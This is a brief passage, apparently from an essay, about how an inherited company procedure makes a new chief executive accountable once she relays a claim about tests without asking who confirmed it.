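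Sometimes nobody designed the procedure, and it developed as the company hired more people. A new chief executive who inherits it is not to blame for how it developed. But once she reads out a claim about tests without asking who confirmed it, she is relying on the procedure, and she is one of the few people who can change it.
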